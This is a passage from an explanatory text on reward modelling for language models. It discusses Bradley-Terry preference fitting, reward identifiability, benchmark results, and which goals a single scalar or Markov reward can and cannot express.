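The gap between two answers' scores depends on how often labellers disagree about the pair, not on how much the difference matters to them. In a made-up case, two answers are identical except that one contains a spelling mistake, and 99% of labellers choose the one without it, so the gap is 4.6. Two other answers are identical except that one recommends a dangerous dose. Only 40% of labellers notice and reject it, and the rest choose at random, so the safe answer wins 70% of the time and the gap is 0.85.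 The spelling mistake therefore lowers the score more than five times as much as the dangerous dose does.

If all the labellers choose the same answer, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores grows, so no finite gap minimises it. The final gap depends on when training stops and on what the model has learned from other pairs.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions under which the rate of disagreement measures a difference in quality. Every response has one true value. Each labeller misjudges the two values by some personal error and picks the response that then looks better. The difference between the two errors follows the logistic curve, with the same spread for every prompt and every pair. Replacing the logistic curve with a bell curve gives an older model by the psychologist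 Louis Thurstone. The spelling example breaks the last assumption, since labellers make far more errors about doses than about spelling. Sun and colleagues add that the same formula follows if the randomness lies in each contest and not in the labellers, so the fit alone doesn't show whether a minority of labellers had different tastes or made mistakes.

Real datasets seldom contain 100 votes on one pair. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with the Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of competing language models. Its ranking of 130 models used more than 1.7 million votes, so each model took part in over 26,000 contests on average. In a reward-modelling dataset, each response typically appears in only one comparison, and a single vote cannot show how often people would disagree about that pair.

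The reward model makes up for this by pooling pairs that have similar hidden states. Suppose one number in the hidden state recorded whether an answer asks a follow-up question. If answers that ask one won 73% of thousands of comparisons with otherwise similar answers, the weight on that number would settle near 1. Any new answer that asks a follow-up question would then gain a point. Real hidden states don't separate features this neatly, but pooling is how a reward model can score text that no labeller has read.

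Sun and colleagues prove that pooling can work in principle. If the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of the numbers that represent the text, a neural network fitted with this loss approaches the true reward, up to an added constant, as the number of comparisons grows. Their analysis also supports comparing responses of similar quality, because small errors in probability change the log odds much more when the preference is nearly certain. An error that turns 50% into 50.5% changes the log odds by 0.02, while one that turns 99% into 99.5% changes them by 0.70.

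### What unlimited comparisons could reveal

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much of a reward function would remain unknown even with infinite data. In their setting, an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward for each move. A trajectory is a complete run from a starting state, and a fragment is any stretch of consecutive moves. A judge compares two trajectories or two fragments by total reward, either perfectly or with logistic noise, which makes mistakes more likely when the totals are close.

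| What the judge compares | What the comparisons leave unknown |
|---|---|
| Fragments, with logistic noise | Only the rewards for moves that cannot happen |
| Complete trajectories, with logistic noise | Potential shaping with one shared potential for all starting states, and the rewards for moves that no run can reach |
| Fragments, without noise | The rewards for impossible moves and at least the overall scale; in some tasks, everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |
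| Complete trajectories, without noise | At least everything left unknown with noise, and also the overall scale |

Noisy judgements carry more information than perfect ones. A perfect judge always chooses the better run, however small or large the difference, so its choices reveal only the order. A noisy judge makes more mistakes on close pairs, so the rate of mistakes shows how large the difference is. Comparing fragments reveals more than comparing complete runs because the judge may compare a single move with an empty fragment, which has a reward of zero, and this fixes the zero point of the scale.

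These results need two strong assumptions. The first is infinite data, meaning that the judge compares each pair so many times that the exact probability of each choice becomes known. The second is that the noise in the judge's choices follows the logistic curve, with a steepness that the learner knows. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise would not reveal magnitudes in this way, and that people are unlikely to fit the assumed model perfectly.

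The steepness matters for text because different labellers make mistakes at different rates, so the unit of the score depends on who made the comparisons. If doctors chose answer A over B 95% of the time and hurried labellers did so 73% of the time, the two answers' scores would differ by 2.9 in a model fitted to the doctors' choices and by 1 in a model fitted to the hurried labellers' choices.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, since any score that does so will pick out the best one. They propose a simpler method, which trains an ordinary classifier to label each response separately as a winner or a loser and uses the classifier's log odds as the reward. Their argument holds when a system samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, but not for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the sizes of the gaps between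 scores also affect the best policy. Doubling the scores of the three ibuprofen answers to 4, 2 and 0 keeps their order, but at $\beta=1$ it raises the best policy's probability of giving the careful answer from 53% to 80%. Developers could undo a uniform doubling by also doubling $\beta$, but no single $\beta$ can undo a distortion that stretches some gaps and shrinks others.

### A free constant for every prompt

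In the result on complete trajectories, the judge may compare runs that begin in different starting states, which ties all the starting states to one shared potential. For a language model, the prompt is the starting state, and labellers normally compare only responses to the same prompt. Nothing then ties one prompt to another. If $c(x)$ is any function of the prompt, the shifted score $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$ satisfies

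$$r'(x,y_1)-r'(x,y_2)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),$$

so it predicts the same probability for every comparison and has the same loss.

Suppose one reward model scores the three ibuprofen answers 2, 1 and 0, and scores three poems about autumn 2, 1 and 0 as well. A second model gives the ibuprofen answers the same scores but gives the poems 7, 6 and 5. Both models fit every comparison in the dataset equally well. But the second model scores the worst poem above the best ibuprofen answer, so developers who used it to filter training data with a cut-off of 4 would keep all the poems and discard all the ibuprofen answers.

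A trained reward model still has some constant for each prompt, because one set of weights scores all prompts. Those constants depend on the network's initial weights, its architecture and the course of training, and do not reflect anything a labeller expressed.

This problem does not affect reinforcement learning, because adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the best policy, but it does affect any use of the raw score by itself. A developer cannot tell from a score of 3 whether an answer is good enough to send to a patient, and three dreadful answers can receive the same scores as three excellent ones if the gaps in quality within each set are the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, whether its predicted probabilities match the observed rates, and the behaviour it leads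 to, rather than treating its score as an absolute value.

Comparing responses to different prompts would replace the separate constants with a single one. Sun and colleagues favour such comparisons because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in value, so labellers should make fewer mistakes. In one of their worked examples, labellers choose correctly about 67% of the time, and quadrupling the variance of the responses' values raises this to 78%. But a labeller choosing between a medical answer and a poem may favour the response whose prompt was easier to answer well, and the reward model would learn that preference too.

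Another option is to ask people for absolute judgements as well. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a reward model that gives each response a probability distribution over a fixed set of ratings. To predict a comparison, the model computes the chance that a rating drawn for one response is higher than a rating drawn for the other. Some training responses are also labelled good, normal or bad, and training moves their probability into the matching part of the scale. The labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by only 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points across four model sizes, so their main benefit is to give the scale a fixed meaning, which comparisons alone cannot do.

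### When a Bradley–Terry score exists

All of this supposes that some set of scores fits the preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data and ask when that is true. Let $P(y_1,y_2\mid x)$ be the probability that a comparison drawn from the data for prompt $x$ has winner $y_1$ and loser $y_2$. A Bradley–Terry score exists exactly when some positive function $h$ satisfies

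$$\frac{P(y_1,y_2\mid x)}{P(y_2,y_1\mid x)}=\frac{h(x,y_1)}{h(x,y_2)}$$

for every pair that the data compare. The left side is the odds that $y_1$ beats $y_2$, and $h$ is the strength in the original formula, so the score is $\log h$. Multiplying $h$ by any positive function of the prompt leaves the right side unchanged, which is the free constant again.

For three responses, the condition means that the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each preference has odds of about 2.7 to 1, so the odds of A over C must be about 7.3 to 1, or 88%. Suppose that people prefer A to C only 75% of the time. The majority preferences still give the consistent order A, B, C, but no set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces all three percentages.

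Training still produces scores in such a case. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, training finds the available scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones. They measure closeness by the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities for each pair, averaged over pairs according to how often each appears in the data. The scores therefore depend on which comparisons the developers collected. The next table shows the scores for the three answers, assuming that labellers compare A with B as often as B with C.

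| How often labellers compare A with C | Predicted: A over B | Predicted: B over C | Predicted: A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| As often as each other pair | 67% | 67% | 81% |
| Ten times as often as each other pair | 64% | 64% | 76% |
| *True preferences* | *73%* | *73%* | *75%* |

The people and their preferences are the same in every row, so the choice of pairs alone reduces the gap between A and B from 1 to less than 0.6.

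Pukdee and colleagues tested the prediction on synthetic data. They generated preferences from a known score, then altered them so that no score fitted exactly but the known score was still the closest fit. Models trained on either version converged on the known score. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones. Part of the second error arises because no score fits the altered preferences exactly, and more data would not remove that part.

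Their analysis also gives the score a second meaning. If the winning and losing responses to each prompt are drawn independently of each other, a Bradley–Terry score always exists and equals

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)},$$

where $p_+$ is the probability of a response among the winners and $p_-$ its probability among the losers. A response that makes up 8% of winners and 2% of losers has a score of $\log 4$, or about 1.4. Conversely, whenever a Bradley–Terry score exists, some dataset of this independent kind would show the same preferences.

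Pukdee and colleagues point out that developers can meet this condition by having one system write the "good" responses and another write the "bad" ones. According to the formula, the score then measures how much more likely a text is to come from the first system than from the second, so if the first system also has a habit of opening with a compliment, compliments will raise the score. If somebody instead edits a losing response to produce the winner, the two are dependent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that a Bradley–Terry score may then fit poorly.

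### Margins and connections between pairs

Even when an exact score exists, a finite dataset may not be enough to find it. Pukdee and colleagues identify two influences on how well the fitted score ranks new pairs. One is the margin, which is the gap between the true scores of two responses. An error of 0.3 in the estimated gap cannot reverse a gap of 2 but can easily reverse a gap of 0.1. In a test with 16 items, they spaced the true scores evenly without changing their order, which widened the smallest gaps. Models trained on few comparisons became substantially more accurate.

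Connectivity depends on which pairs the labellers compare. If they compare A only with B and C only with D, their choices cannot show whether A is better than C. In general, for any two candidate scoring functions, we can divide their disagreement about the score gaps within the training pairs by their disagreement on the test responses. The connectivity $\lambda$ is the lowest such ratio. When $\lambda$ is low, two functions can agree almost perfectly on the pairs the labellers judged and still rank the test responses differently.

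A bound on accuracy combines the two. If the candidate functions include the true one, then with high probability, for every positive $k$,

$$\text{accuracy}\;\geq\;\Pr\big(|\text{margin}|\geq k\big)-\frac{D\,C}{k^{2}\lambda}.$$

Here $D$ is a constant, and $C$ grows with the flexibility of the candidate functions and shrinks with the number of comparisons. The first term is the share of test pairs that are at least $k$ apart. The second term bounds the effect of estimation error, which is greater when connectivity is low.

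Pukdee and colleagues also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference datasets and tested all of them on responses from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so accuracy here means agreement with that model rather than with people.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
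| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise comparisons about safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. SHP had smaller margins than either but higher connectivity and better accuracy. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite having smaller margins and lower connectivity. Still, the results fit the idea that 10,000 comparisons are less useful if they concern the wrong kind of text.

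### What a learned score adds

Despite these ambiguities, a learned score can capture qualities that are easier to recognise than to define, such as tone. Lambert gives the example of someone panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the person to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another gives similar advice but first acknowledges that the situation is stressful. Most people could say which reply they would rather receive, but it would be very hard to write a rule that assigns the right amount of warmth to every message. A reward model can learn such distinctions from comparisons.

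Much of what a reward model can distinguish comes from the language model it is built on. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several base models on the same preference data. In mathematics, those built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 did better than those built on Llama-family models ten times as large, in line with Qwen's own strength in the subject. Training on comparisons determines which properties of a text the reward model rewards, but it can only reward properties that its hidden state already represents or comes to represent during training.

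Malik and colleagues also built a test of how well reward models judge new text. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. In most categories, each prompt comes with one correct response and three faulty ones, and the reward model succeeds only if it gives the correct response the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The highest-scoring model in the published ranking, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but 77.6% in mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". A short program can check perfectly whether a response avoids a letter, so there is good reason to use a hand-written reward for that instruction.

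One category tests the size of the gaps between scores as well as the order of the scores. For a request such as "Name a color of the rainbow", every right answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among right answers. A reward model that scored "red" far above "green" would push a policy to answer "red" every time. The leading model scored 81.2 in this category.

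Agreement with people's actual choices is much lower. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists scores between about 57% and 68% for reward models that return a single number, on a benchmark of human preferences where guessing gives 50%. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, a model that always ranks A higher agrees with only 73% of their choices, and on evenly split pairs no model can do better than chance.

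*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adjust when the prompt changes which response is right. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in features such as formality, length and technical detail, then wrote a prompt to suit each one. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who asks for the precise legal meaning, while a casual, wordy one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models ranked the suitable response above an unsuitable one 70% of the time and picked it out of all four 49% of the time. The model that led Malik and colleagues' ranking reached 68% on pairs. Language models wrote and screened the material, and people inspected only a fifth of it, so some of the apparent errors may be faults in the test. Even so, the results suggest that reward models partly learn which style people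 usually like and favor it when the prompt calls for another.

### Familiar pairs and unfamiliar text

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they set aside before training. This shows whether the model has memorised the training pairs, but the test pairs come from the same policies, prompts and labellers as the training pairs. Suppose the more accurate medical answer is also the longer one in 95% of the pairs, and labellers always choose the more accurate answer. A reward model that measured accuracy would score 100% on the held-out pairs, and one that measured only length would score 95%. Most developers would be pleased with either result. However, the length model would give a high score to a long answer full of errors, which the accuracy model would score low.

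This is low connectivity in practice, since the two scoring functions agree on nearly all the pairs in the data but disagree about text that the data hardly cover. Pukdee and colleagues' guarantee that training recovers the true preferences covers only pairs compared in the data. Skalse and colleagues similarly point out that, for agents, the learned reward in situations very different from those in training depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies.

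Benchmarks with new prompts reduce the problem, because a reward model cannot do well on them just by fitting one dataset. Malik and colleagues found that leading models scored 20 or more points lower on their benchmark than on its predecessor, partly because there were four responses to choose from instead of two. But a benchmark is still a fixed collection of responses, and training a policy can make rare errors common, as it did with the model-based verifiers in mathematics. In the medical example, a policy trained on the second model would produce many of the long, wrong answers that were too rare in the held-out pairs to reveal the fault.

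## Which goals a single number can express

Better comparisons can make a reward model more accurate, but even a perfect reward model would give each response a single number, as an answer key or a rubric does. A single number cannot express some goals, however clearly people understand them. Whether it can express a goal depends partly on what is scored: a step, a whole response or a batch of responses. It also depends on the goal's fit with training, which maximises an average.

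### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

Much work in reinforcement learning assumes that a reward can express any goal. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, according to which "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum (the average weighted by probability) of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out the conditions under which the hypothesis is true.

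One way to describe a goal is as a set of preferences between histories. A history is a record of everything an agent observed and did, which for a chatbot is the prompt and the response. Because chance affects which history occurs, the preferences also have to cover gambles, such as a 90% chance of one history and a 10% chance of another. A policy is a gamble, since it gives each response a probability. A reward expresses the goal if it ranks all policies in the same order as the preferences do.

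A reward that depends only on the agent's latest step can represent a set of preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, and Bowling and colleagues added the fifth.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other | Someone prefers an apple to a banana, prefers the banana, or likes them equally | Some options may not be comparable, such as a just decision and a merciful one |
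| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate prefers apples to chocolate | People's actual choices sometimes go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which is better | Someone who prefers apples to bananas also prefers a coin that pays an apple or chocolate to the same coin paying a banana or chocolate | People may care about a gamble as a whole, for example whether it is fair |
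| Continuity | If A is better than B, and B than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | At some odds, a gamble between an apple and chocolate is as good as a certain banana | Some harms may be too grave to accept at any odds |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a discount that depends only on that step | If later rewards count in full, a dull first hour does not change how much better one evening is than another | The value of a later step may depend on an earlier one |

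Psychologists have shown that people often violate such axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person can have a consistent goal and still choose badly in pursuing it. This reply helps less with reward models, because they learn from those choices.

If the preferences satisfy the first four axioms, every history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$, and the utility of a gamble is the average over its possible histories:

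$$u\Big(\sum_i p_i h_i\Big)=\sum_i p_i\,u(h_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of history $h_i$. Only the zero point and the unit of $u$ are arbitrary. These four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. Each step $t$ after a history $h$ can then earn the change in utility, $u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$, and the rewards add up to the utility of the complete history, apart from a constant. The fifth axiom matters only if the reward must depend on the latest step alone.

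### Strict priorities and small risks

Developers might want a chatbot never to trade safety for helpfulness. It would compare responses on safety first and consider helpfulness only when they were equally safe. Economists call such a ranking lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

A strict priority violates continuity. Suppose the best outcome is a helpful answer that harms nobody, the next best is a refusal, and the worst is an answer that injures someone. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst outcomes to be exactly as good as the refusal. Under a strict priority on avoiding injury, any chance of injury, however small, makes the gamble worse than the refusal. With no chance of injury, the helpful answer is certain and better than the refusal, so no gamble is exactly as good as the refusal.

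Every finite penalty creates a break-even point. Suppose an injury costs 1,000 points. A one-in-10,000 risk of injury then lowers the expected reward by

$$1{,}000\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}=0.1,$$

so the riskier answer scores higher whenever it is more than 0.1 points more helpful. A penalty of a million raises that threshold to 100 points, but a gain of just over 0.1 points would still justify a risk of one in 10 million. An infinite penalty does not help either. Every response with any risk would have an expected reward of minus infinity, so a one-in-ten risk would score the same as a one-in-a-billion risk.

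A single score can put safety ahead of helpfulness when the scorer can classify responses as safe or unsafe with certainty. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 10, adding 1,000 points for safety puts every safe response above every unsafe one. With $\beta=1$, the exponential in the formula for the best policy then makes unsafe responses practically impossible. The difficulty is with risks, because a scorer usually can't determine whether a given answer is safe. For instance, it can't detect whether the person asking about ibuprofen has failing kidneys that they haven't mentioned.

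Always putting lower risk ahead of helpfulness may also be a poor goal. Nearly all medical advice carries some risk, and two answers seldom carry exactly the same risk, so helpfulness would rarely affect which answer is preferred. Doctors accept small risks for real benefits whenever they prescribe a drug. A more practical concern is that a penalty of 1,000 may be far too small.

A limit on harm is a more reasonable alternative. For example, developers might want the most helpful policy that harms people in no more than 1% of its responses. Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this kind can violate both independence and continuity. To see how they violate independence, suppose policy A has a helpfulness of 5 and a harm rate of 0.5%, while policy B has a helpfulness of 8 and a harm rate of 1.5%. The developers prefer A, because B exceeds the limit. If the developers mix each policy half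 and half with one that always refuses, which has no helpfulness and does no harm, the mixture with A has a helpfulness of 2.5 and a harm rate of 0.25%, while the mixture with B has a helpfulness of 4 and a harm rate of 0.75%. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the developers now prefer the one with B. No reward can reproduce this reversal, because mixing both policies with the same third one preserves the order of their average rewards.

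Developers can still try to meet the limit by raising the penalty for harm until the measured rate falls below 1%. But the penalty needed depends on the policy and the prompts, so they would have to find it again whenever either changed.

### Options that people cannot rank

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang to object to completeness. Some values, such as happiness and justice, may have no common measure, and the same may be true of a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Chang points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

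A single score cannot represent two options as incomparable, even if both get the same score. Imagine two replies to someone whose father has died in hospital. One explains frankly that an earlier diagnosis might have saved him, and the other offers comfort and leaves the question for later. Suppose a judge cannot rank them, so the developers give both a score of 5. If an editor then corrects a spelling mistake in the frank reply, its score rises to 5.1 and it ranks above the other. A judge who had found the replies equally good would agree with that ranking, but one who had found them incomparable would still be unable to rank them, because correct spelling does not settle whether frankness or comfort matters more here.

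A scalar reward can respect every ranking that the judges hold, but it also adds rankings that they do not hold. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two video clips as impossible to compare, yet their reward predictor still gave each clip a number. A chatbot must send some reply, but a designer can have it choose one without holding that it is better than the others. Rational choice is also possible without the completeness axiom, and the economist Robert Aumann developed a theory of utility without it in 1962. Abel and colleagues do not propose abandoning scalar rewards, but they advise designers to know which goals they give up by using one.

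### Why no reward produces a fair coin flip

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to flip a coin, and its developers want it to answer "heads" and "tails" equally often. If it answers "heads" with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$p\,r(\text{heads})+(1-p)\,r(\text{tails})=r(\text{tails})+p\,\big(r(\text{heads})-r(\text{tails})\big).$$

This expression is linear in $p$. If one answer has a higher reward, the best policy always gives that answer. If the rewards are equal, every value of $p$ scores the same, so a chatbot that always answers "heads" scores as much as a fair one. So no pair of rewards makes the fair flip the only best behaviour.

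A policy's expected reward is the average of its responses' rewards, weighted by their probabilities, so a mixture of responses can never score higher than the best response in it. A reward that scores each response separately therefore cannot require a chatbot to make half the doctors across its stories women, or to suggest different names to different parents. This is also one reason training can reduce variety.

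These goals violate independence. Under the axiom, someone who finds "heads" and "tails" equally good must find every mixture of them equally good, but the developers want one particular mixture. The economist Maurice Allais described a well-known violation with money in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In each choice, the two options share an 89% chance of the same result, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence requires people to ignore this shared part, so anyone who prefers the certain $1 million should also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million. Defenders of the axiom can call Allais's pattern a mistake, but it is hard to call wanting a fair coin a mistake.

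Developers can express the goal of a fair coin flip by scoring answers in pairs. Suppose the chatbot flips twice independently and earns one point if the two answers differ, so neither answer can be scored alone. If it answers "heads" with probability $p$, its expected reward is $2p(1-p)$. This is 0.5 for a fair flip, 0.42 if it answers "heads" 70% of the time, and zero if it always gives the same answer. The fair flip is therefore the only policy that maximizes the expected reward.

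A KL penalty also changes the result, because the penalty is a curved function of the probabilities and gives the objective a single best policy. If "heads" and "tails" have equal rewards, that policy is the reference policy. So if the reference policy answers "heads" 80% of the time, the best policy does too, even though the judges consider the answers equally good. To make the flip fair, "tails" needs an extra reward of $\beta\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 0.14 when $\beta$ is 0.1. If the developers later halve $\beta$ and keep the same rewards, the best policy answers "tails" 80% of the time. Developers can reach almost any distribution this way, but only by tailoring the rewards to the reference policy and to $\beta$, and the rewards then no longer measure how good the answers are.

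A similar problem arises when a goal depends on several averages. Suppose a chatbot can give three answers. A scores 10 for accuracy and 0 for warmth, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 for both. The developers judge a policy by its average accuracy or its average warmth, whichever is lower. Always giving C scores 4, while always giving A scores 0, as does always giving B. Alternating between A and B scores 5, because both averages are 5. But no reward for single answers can rank alternating above both always giving A and always giving B.

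Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that when a goal ranks policies by several average rewards, a single reward can reproduce the ranking only if a weighted sum of those averages would too. No weighted sum can reproduce the rankings produced by strict priorities, limits, or scoring a policy by whichever average is lower, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy satisfies. The theorem resembles one that John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining several people's preferences.

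A single number can express the goal if the developers want each answer, rather than the averages, to be balanced. They can score each answer by its accuracy or warmth, whichever is lower. C then earns 4, while A, B and any mixture of the two earn 0.

### Rewards that depend only on the latest step

The step-by-step rewards of robots and game-playing agents are typically Markov, meaning they depend only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks such rewards can express. They chose Markov rewards partly because these are standard and partly because a reward that depends on the entire history may be too complex to learn.

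"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of complete runs. The rankings may leave some pairs undecided. Under each definition, the paper finds tasks that no Markov reward can express.

One of their examples is based on the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. In a simple version, an agent passes through two states and chooses action 1 or action 2 in each. Its choices are acceptable if it takes each action once. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the rewards for the two actions in the first state, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ the rewards in the second. The total rewards are as follows.

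| First action | Second action | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Yes | $a_1+b_2$ |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | $a_2+b_1$ |
| 1 | 1 | No | $a_1+b_1$ |
| 2 | 2 | No | $a_2+b_2$ |

The two acceptable totals and the two unacceptable totals have the same sum, $a_1+a_2+b_1+b_2$, so the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal, the unacceptable ones are optimal too. The task violates the fifth axiom because the right action in the second state depends on the action in the first. "Always move in the same direction" fails on a grid for a similar reason.

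Another example is the goal of taking one particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can distinguish policies that differ only in that state. Bowling and colleagues do not count this as a limit on reward, because the policies produce identical histories and so a preference between them is not a preference about outcomes. A similar problem arises in practice with chatbots, because the average reward over the training prompts cannot distinguish two policies that differ only on other prompts.

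Abel and colleagues also checked how common inexpressible tasks are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, for small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable Markov reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that, for a fully known, finite environment, either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

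Making one chosen policy optimal is much easier than ranking every policy correctly. Skalse and Abate show that some Markov reward always makes the chosen policy optimal if that policy takes a fixed action in each state. They still want the reward to rank the other policies correctly, because training usually ends with one of them instead of the optimal policy.

Attitudes to risk create a further problem. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that always earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious designer might prefer the certain 5. Economists represent such caution with a utility that rises more slowly as the total grows. If utility is the square root of the total, the certain option has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an average utility of 1.66.

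A Markov reward generally cannot represent a utility equal to the square root of total points, because the value of another point depends on how many the agent already has. Going from 0 to 1 point adds 1 to this utility, while going from 100 to 101 adds about 0.05, yet a Markov reward must give both steps the same reward. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank every possible run in the same order, one total equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a second constant. Their proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which nearly all applications satisfy.

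Skalse and Abate's last class consists of modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". A robot that walks through a door breaks this instruction if the door locks behind it, even if the robot never tries to go back. A designer who knows the building can subtract points for passing through the doors that lock, but in another building that reward may penalise the wrong doors. Skalse and Abate prove that a suitable reward exists for every modal task in any one known environment. But no ordinary reward works in all environments, unless the task does not really depend on what is possible.

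### Which limits remain for text

The problems that come from ignoring earlier steps don't arise in text generation, because a language model's state before each token consists of the prompt and all the tokens so far. Two responses that have diverged never return to a common state, so the possible responses form a tree. At the last token, the state contains the complete response, so a score given there is formally Markov even though it can depend on every word.

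A two-sentence response may use British or American spelling, but it should not mix them. A scorer that judges each sentence separately and adds the points cannot rank both consistent responses above both mixed ones. This is the exclusive-or problem with the acceptable and unacceptable cases reversed. A scorer that reads the whole response can give one point to a consistent response and none to a mixed one.

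Skalse and Abate's result on risk also has an exception for tree-shaped environments, where a second reward can transform the total in any way the designer likes. They consider the exception minor because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would not carry over to another. Their objection is weaker for a single written answer. Each new token extends the text, so the possible answers form a tree, and the scorer receives the finished text, so a developer can take the square root of its score without knowing anything else.

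| Goal | Separate rewards for each step | One score for the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| Use one spelling throughout | No | Yes |
| Make every response both accurate and warm | No | Yes |
| Be cautious about a response's total score | No | Yes |
| Answer "heads" and "tails" equally often | No | No, without a KL penalty or scores for batches |
| Keep harm below 1% of responses | No | No |
| Never accept more risk for more helpfulness | No | No |
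| Leave two replies unranked | No | No |
| Keep every action reversible | Only in a known environment | Only if the text shows what is reversible |

The "yes" entries mean that a suitable score exists, but it may not be possible to write it down or learn it. Bowling and colleagues warn that a reward based on the whole history may need more memory or computation than a real scorer has. The last row matters most for chatbots that use tools. If a coding assistant deletes a file, its transcript may look the same whether or not the computer keeps a backup.

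### One reward or several

Four DeepMind researchers proposed in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities arise from maximising a reward in a sufficiently rich environment. This is a bolder claim than the reward hypothesis, which concerns only the goals a reward can express. The researchers still assume that the reward is a single number, and write that it can represent weighted objectives, attitudes to risk and vague goals that people recognise only when they see them. Singh and Precup also co-wrote the 2021 paper on the limits of Markov rewards.

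The best evidence Silver and colleagues give comes from the board game Go. Researchers had long treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives, and combining the solutions proved very difficult. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, received only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of each game. It learned all these skills together, and the same method worked for chess. Silver and colleagues argue that a general solution to reward maximisation would also cover special cases, such as problems with several objectives, whereas a specialised solution usually does not generalise.

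Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reverse this argument in *Scalar reward is not enough*. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so methods for lists also cover single rewards, while methods for single rewards cover only that one case. They add that a single number cannot represent a strict priority, and that a weighted sum cannot select certain compromises. The answers with different accuracy and warmth illustrate the second point. If the two weights add up to 1, C always scores 4 and at least one of A and B scores 5 or more, so no weighting makes C the best answer. This objection is sound for weighted sums but not for all single scores, since scoring each answer by the lower of its accuracy and warmth selects C.

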